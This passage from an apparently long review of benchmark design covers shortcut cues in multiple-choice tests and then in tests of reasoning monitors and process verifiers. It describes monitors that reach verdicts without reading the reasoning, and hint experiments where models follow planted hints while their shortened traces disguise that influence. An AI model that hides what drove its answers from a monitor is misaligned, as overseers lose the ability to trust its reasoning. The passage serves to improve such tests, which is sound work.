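Models kept nearly the same order on the text benchmarks, where the rank correlation between ordinary and pooled scores was 0.87 to 0.97. The order changed more on the image and video benchmarks, where the correlation was 0.65 to 0.82. InternVL3-8B, for example, ranked fourth of nine models on the ordinary MMMU-Pro questions and last on the pooled ones.

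A pooled option may also be a correct answer to a neighbouring question. Three models screened 1,500 QuALITY questions for this problem, and at least two of them named another acceptable option for 7.5% of the questions. Removing every group that contained such a question raised the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered perfectly from 52.0% to 56.2%.

Pooling doesn't force a model to use the passage. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the passages from RACE, a reading test from school exams, models lost 43% of their accuracy on the ordinary questions and 37% on the pooled ones. Cues in the wording could also survive pooling, since a model that recognises right answers by their style would only have to match five likely answers to five questions.

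The researchers also deleted some right answers from the pools and allowed models to reply "none". Seven of the eight open models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the QuALITY questions whose right answer was missing. Printing "none of these" as an option in ordinary multiple-choice questions made all 11 models better at detecting a missing answer, but ten of them also rejected more questions whose right answer was present. Scores on "none of the above" tests therefore depend partly on how the test offers that choice.

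### Removing the options altogether

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a model answers in its own words and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. Because the first model sees no options, it can't find the answer by eliminating some of them or picking the odd one out. The second model doesn't have to solve the question.

To measure how well a grading method agrees with the correct grades, they used Scott's π:

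π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If both methods mark half of the answers correct, a π of 0.26 means that they agree on 63% of them.

The researchers first used MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check exactly:

| Method | Agreement with exact grading (π) |
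|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

When multiple choice disagreed with exact grading, it had usually given credit to a model that could not produce the answer itself. But the table overstates how much worse multiple choice is than answer matching. Answer matching graded the same written answers as the exact grader, while multiple choice required a separate attempt at each problem. A model that solves a problem once may fail the next time, so even two perfectly graded attempts would not agree completely.

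Two of the researchers hand-graded the written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other.

Several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers. Gemma-3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while some small commercial chat models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to discuss.

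The main drawback was the loss of questions. Many questions make sense only with their options or have several right answers, and removing these cut the datasets by more than half. Law, history and psychology lost more than the sciences. VCR would probably lose many questions too, since there can be several reasonable explanations for a gesture in a film still.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would mark a vague answer or a list of possible answers as correct. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only with the matcher would be suspect. Answer matching also doesn't show whether a model needed the passage or picture, so designers still have to test that separately.

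### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Shortcut it removes or weakens | Shortcut it leaves | New fault it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting questions one model solves blind | Cues that this model can use | Cues that stronger or specially trained models can use | Unfairly low scores for similar models |
| Deleting questions a model finds easy with full input | Patterns that simple classifiers can learn | Patterns that the filter's model misses | More ambiguous or mislabelled questions, unstable rankings |
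| Matching distractors to the picture and refining them | Some word overlap, the odd one out | Part of the word overlap | Distractors that are also right |
| Adding model-written options | Lucky guesses | Differences between right and wrong options | Implausible distractors, several right answers |
| Using options that refer to statements in the question | Clues in the options alone | Elimination through partial knowledge | Options that are harder to follow |
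| Adding "None of the above" | Picking the least implausible option | Differences in style | Wrong keys on "best answer" questions, reluctance to choose it |
| Pooling options | Eliminating a question's own distractors | Answering without the passage or picture | Options that also answer another question |
| Matching free answers to a reference | All clues in the options | Answering without the passage or picture | Fewer and less varied questions, answers that fool the matcher |

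## Testing systems that check another model's reasoning

A reasoning monitor judges the trace, or chain of thought, that another model writes before it answers. A step-by-step verifier, or process reward model, is a monitor that checks whether each step is sound. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish verifiers that give each step a numerical score from those that write out their own reasoning about it. An outcome verifier judges only the final answer (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*).

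A test for monitors needs flawed reasoning traces as well as sound ones, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by approving everything. The flawed traces serve the same purpose as distractors in a multiple-choice question. If they differ from the sound ones in length, style or final answer, a monitor may be able to pick them out without following the reasoning.

### Choosing the right reason in VCR

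VCR offers a precedent, because its second task is to choose the rationale for a right answer. The table compares test results on the two tasks:

| Test-taker | Choosing the answer | Choosing the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, options only | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| BERT, all the text but no picture | 53.9% | 64.5% |
| R2C, text and picture | 65.1% | 67.3% |
| People, text and picture | 91.0% | 93.0% |

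Without the picture, BERT chose the correct rationale 64.5% of the time, which is equivalent to solving 53% of the items and guessing on the rest. R2C, the VCR team's full model, used the picture and scored less than 3 points higher. The two models differ in other ways, but *From Recognition to Cognition* also reports a version of R2C without visual features. It scored 4 points lower than the full model on rationales and almost 11 points lower on answers. The models were mostly choosing rationales by how well they fitted the text.

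In the question about a teacher who catches two people whispering, for example, the right rationale for switching their seats is that teachers separate students who talk in class. The three wrong rationales are about cramped plane seats, people who want to sit near a stage, and a plane that is almost full. All four fit the word "seats", but only the right one also explains the whispering.

*From Recognition to Cognition* suggests that the penalty on similarity causes the problem, because it makes the four rationales so different that some are bound to be better justifications than others. But the penalty was tiny for rationales. At λ = 0.01, a candidate that was 99% likely to mean the same as the right rationale lost less than 5% of its relevance score. The rationales probably differ so much mainly because people wrote them about different scenes.

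Matching tags are another clue. Ye and Kovashka found that the right rationale shares the most person tags with the text in 65.2% of items. Swapping tags and pronouns, as described earlier, lowered four models' scores on rationales by 4 to 6 points for questions about one person. Hiding one word in each rationale lowered three of the models' scores by 18 to 20 points, a larger drop than for answers, even though rationales are twice as long. But the models needed more than a few words, as they scored between 38% and 49% when only three words of each rationale were left.

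These results come from question answering, so applying them to monitors is an inference. A monitor usually judges one trace at a time and has no others to compare it with. Flawed reasoning also usually addresses the right problem and goes wrong at a particular step, so matching topics should help less than it does in VCR, though other cues may help more.

### Wrong solutions sampled from models

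A natural way to collect flawed reasoning is to have models solve hard problems and keep their mistakes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* this way from 3,400 solutions that 12 open models wrote for mathematics problems. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged that there was none. The team kept a solution only if three experts agreed.

The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, then discarded the wrong-answer solutions (less than 1%) in which the experts had found no error. Every remaining solution with a wrong answer therefore counts as flawed. A monitor that can solve the problem itself could flag all of these and approve the rest without reading the steps.

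The test's published composition shows how well this rule would do. The four groups of problems run from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) to olympiad level:

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions that contain an error | Flawed solutions the rule catches | All solutions the rule sorts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 97% | 98% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 84% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 76% | 84% |
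| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 66% | 74% |

The rule never flags a sound solution. It is weakest on Omni-MATH, where about half of the right answers rest on faulty reasoning.

No monitor could get a high official score this way, because *ProcessBench* also requires it to locate the earliest error. Guessing would help a little, since many of the errors come in the first few steps.

The model that wrote a solution is another possible clue. On the GSM8K problems, 37 of the 41 solutions by the small model Qwen2-1.5B are flawed, compared with 2 of the 23 by Qwen2.5-72B. A monitor given only the name of the model that wrote each solution could classify 68.5% of them correctly by always giving the more common verdict for that model. Flawed solutions also tend to be longer, averaging 6.8 steps on the MATH problems compared with 6.0 for sound ones.

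These calculations show that the cues exist, but the evidence that monitors use them is only indirect. Khalifa and colleagues found that ordinary models, when asked to check a solution, sometimes tried to solve the problem from scratch. They noticed this because it led to verdicts in the wrong format, so they could not tell how often models that gave valid verdicts had done the same.

Some verifiers learn to rely on the final answer during training. Labelling every step by hand is slow, so some developers count a step as right if a model can continue from it to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues argue that this mislabels many steps, because models often reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Math-Shepherd, a verifier trained on such labels, scored 31.5 on *ProcessBench*, while one that the team trained on human labels scored 56.5. A verifier's score is the harmonic mean of its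 accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. The two verifiers had different base models, which could explain some of the gap. The best model tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 87.9.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Proofs usually have no separate final answer, so a system checking them lacks the strongest cue in *ProcessBench*. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 888 machine-written proofs for university-level problems, distinguishing fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix.

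Each monitor received two scores. The first counted only whether the monitor correctly accepted or rejected the proof. The second also required its explanation to agree with the experts' notes. A language model compared the explanations with the notes, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

| Monitor | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
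|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected an invalid proof, its reasons were wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. The test scores each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. Requiring sound reasons lowered the average score across 11 models by 9.0 points. When the test appeared in July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score, 65.1.

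This is direct evidence that a correct verdict doesn't mean the monitor found the error. It doesn't show what led to those verdicts. A monitor could have responded to something superficial, or correctly detected a gap in the proof but described it badly.

The choice of proofs may also have introduced a bias. The team had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each proof several times and favoured proofs on which its verdicts varied. This removes easy cases, but filtering with one model can make a test unfairly hard for that model, as earlier sections described. Intern-S2-Preview-35B scored lowest of the 11, at 46.4, but it is also one of the weaker models at writing proofs, so the filter may not be the cause.

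### Planted hints

A test of honesty has to establish what influenced a model's answer. Researchers often do this by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model switches to the suggested option. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used eight kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong option. One was a professor's opinion, and another encouraged the model to use restricted information.

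The hint itself can become a shortcut for the monitor. If all the flawed reasoning traces come from questions with a hint and all the sound ones from questions without, the monitor can tell them apart just by detecting the hint. A fair test therefore also needs traces in which the model noticed the hint but did not rely on it.

Yang and colleagues found that their monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raised many false alarms. For the model Qwen3-14B, they report a false-alarm measure of 54.7% and a miss measure of 2.3%. They calculated the false-alarm measure by multiplying the share of all traces that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. This product equals the share of traces with both properties only if the two are statistically independent, but a good monitor should flag traces less often when the model kept its answer.

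The conclusion probably still holds. The larger models switched to the hinted option about 20% of the time. If Qwen3-14B did the same, then based on the reported figures, the monitor flagged about 89% of the traces and the model kept its answer in about 62%. Even if these two groups overlap as little as possible, about half of all traces would be false alarms (89% + 62% − 100% = 51%). Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitor relied too heavily on local wording, such as whether the trace mentioned the hint. They base this explanation on examples, so it is less certain than the false alarms.

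Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. Their score rewards a monitor for detecting a hint's influence and for correctly clearing uninfluenced traces, with or without a hint. The monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, could read only the reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers added a sentence to 150 medical questions stating, for example, that most of the test-taker's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. The monitor scored 0.87 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B's ordinary traces and 0.62 after training made the traces much shorter.

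The monitor's failures suggest that it did not rely on searching for words like "colleagues", although such a search could in principle do well here. In many of the shortened traces, Qwen3-4B still mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. The share of hinted answers explained this way rose from 11% to 37%. A word search would have flagged these traces, but the monitor tended to miss them.

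### Inserted errors and matched styles

Researchers can also make a flawed text by adding an error to a sound one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this for part of *RM-Bench*, which tests reward models (systems that score a model's responses, often to guide its training). Reward models score whole responses, not only the reasoning, but the mathematics and programming questions in *RM-Bench* include worked solutions.

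For general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. In one pair explaining Schrödinger's cat, the answers are identical except that the wrong one says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer answer that was also wrong 4.66.

For mathematics and programming, the team sampled answers from GPT-4o until it had a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. A judge cannot pick the right answer by recognising the stronger model, because both answers come from the same model. The section on harmful requests lacks this protection, because GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a Llama model without safety restrictions wrote the harmful replies.

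Each response comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer is more elaborate in three of them, the styles match in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three. A judge that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100%, 50% and 0% on these groups, for an average of 50%, the same as chance.

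Style can outweigh content when reward models judge other models' work. One of the leading reward models of 2024 averaged 70.1% over all comparisons, but scored 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. *AdaJudge* (2026), which also studies reward models, still uses the same three scores.

The right and wrong answers are not perfectly matched in length. In the long, unformatted answers to general questions, the wrong versions average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so preferring the shorter answer would help a judge. The corresponding averages for mathematics are 504 and 500.

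Inserting an error into a long chain of reasoning may leave another clue. If an editor changes "x = 3" to "x = 2" in one step but later steps still use 3, a monitor can spot the mismatch without knowing which value is right. A real mistake usually carries through to later steps. V and colleagues warn that verifiers trained on synthetic data can learn spurious patterns, but this particular clue is an inference from how the edited traces are made.

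### What a withheld-reasoning score reveals

The main scores reported for *ProcessBench*, *AdvancedMathBench* and the two hint tests come from monitors that could read the reasoning. To interpret these scores, readers also need to know how well the monitors do without the reasoning.

In an invented test, a monitor judges 200 traces, half of them sound and half flawed. It gets 85% right. When it sees only the problem and the final answer, it gets 75% right. By the correction for guessing, the second score is equivalent to a shortcut on half of the items:

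s = (2 × 0.75 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.50

The monitor would then get 100 items right by the shortcut and 50 of the other 100 by guessing. With the reasoning visible, it gets 170 right. If it still uses every shortcut, 100 of these come from the shortcut items and 70 from the items that require it to read the reasoning. Its accuracy on those items is then 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The 70% is a lower limit, because we can't tell from the two totals whether the monitor uses the shortcut when it can read the reasoning. If it doesn't, it could be 85% accurate on both halves.

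Lewis-Lim and colleagues report a similar baseline for a different task. They gave other models a question and a model's answer to it, and had them predict the same model's answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning. They measured the benefit of the reasoning as

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

This is the correction for guessing, but with the score when the reasoning is withheld used in place of the chance score. In the invented test, it gives (0.85 − 0.75)/0.25 = 40%. The measured values for three models were 30% to 38% before the training that shortened their reasoning.

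The researchers avoided stronger predictors because those do better without the reasoning and so have less to gain from it. Strong monitors may also do better without the reasoning, so a designer who measures the baseline with a weak monitor could underestimate how well a stronger one would do without it.

### When a cue is legitimate evidence

A cue is arguably legitimate evidence if it also holds in real use. A teacher who sees a wrong answer knows that the working probably contains an error. *ProcessBench* supports this, since experts almost never found a wrong answer without an error in the steps. There is therefore little reason to want a monitor that ignores the answer.

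A monitor that looks for flawed reasoning by checking final answers could do very well on a test but miss most of the flawed reasoning in real use, if the monitored model is wrong less often there. On the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*, half of the final answers are wrong by design, and checking them catches 84% of the flawed solutions. Suppose that in real use the model gets 90% of its answers right, and that 18.8% of the solutions with right answers still contain an error. Out of 100 solutions, 10 would have wrong answers and about 17 would have right answers with flawed reasoning. Checking the answers would catch 10 of these 27, or 37%.

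The cue also works only if the monitor can solve the problem, which is least likely when the monitored model is much more capable. It may not help at all in tests of honesty, because a model can give the right answer whether or not a hint influenced it.

Training experiments also suggest that a model's reasoning contains information that its final answer lacks. In *PRIME* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 37.1% accuracy when training rewarded only correct final answers, and 41.7% when the reasoning also had to be consistent. A larger model improved from 43.2% to 47.1%. The experiment measured the accuracy of the trained models, not of the monitor that checked their reasoning, but a monitor that checked only final answers should not have raised accuracy above the answer-only result.

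Other cues are less clearly legitimate. Recognising Qwen2-1.5B's style helps on *ProcessBench* because the test mixes solutions from weak and strong models, but it would not help a monitor assigned to a single model.

### Designing a test that requires reading

Designers should run every monitor with and without the reasoning and report both scores. Training a model on only the problems and final answers is also worthwhile, as in the stress test for image benchmarks. Running the monitor on the reasoning without the problem would expose cues in length and style. The evidence for these checks comes mainly from question answering, where tests that hide part of the input have repeatedly exposed shortcuts.

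Matched pairs remove many cues at once. Each pair should contain one sound and one flawed reasoning trace from the same model on the same problem, with the same final answer and similar length. A monitor that ignores the reasoning has to give both traces the same verdict, so it gets exactly one right. If a pair counts only when both verdicts are right, this monitor scores zero, while random guessing scores 25% on average. *RM-Bench* shows that matched pairs are practical, though the two responses in each of its mathematics pairs have different final answers.

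*ProcessBench* includes 1,179 sound and 521 flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Scoring a checker only on these would make the final answer useless as a cue. The problem's difficulty would still be a cue, because solutions with right answers contain errors far more often on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. Pairing a sound and a flawed solution to the same problem would remove that cue too.

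The flawed traces should come from several sources, such as natural mistakes, inserted errors and planted hints, because each method is likely to leave different clues. Designers can then develop a monitor on some sources and test it on one they held back. Each source also needs sound traces that went through the same process. For example, if a language model rewrites traces to insert errors, it should also rewrite some sound traces without inserting any. This advice is largely inferred from benchmarks like HellaSwag, where a difference in authorship revealed the answers.

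Designers should report separate scores for right and wrong final answers, for hints the model followed and hints it resisted, and for each source of flawed traces. In the results on proofs and hints, a single total would have hidden both the unsound explanations and the false alarms. Designers should also check whether the monitor identified the actual error.

Accuracy on sound traces and accuracy on flawed traces should also be reported separately. If nine proofs in ten were valid, the rates in *AdvancedMathBench* would give Claude Opus 4.8 an overall accuracy of 90.6% and GPT-5.5 78.3%, even though GPT-5.5 rejects almost twice as many invalid proofs. A monitor that accepted every proof would score 90% on the same set.
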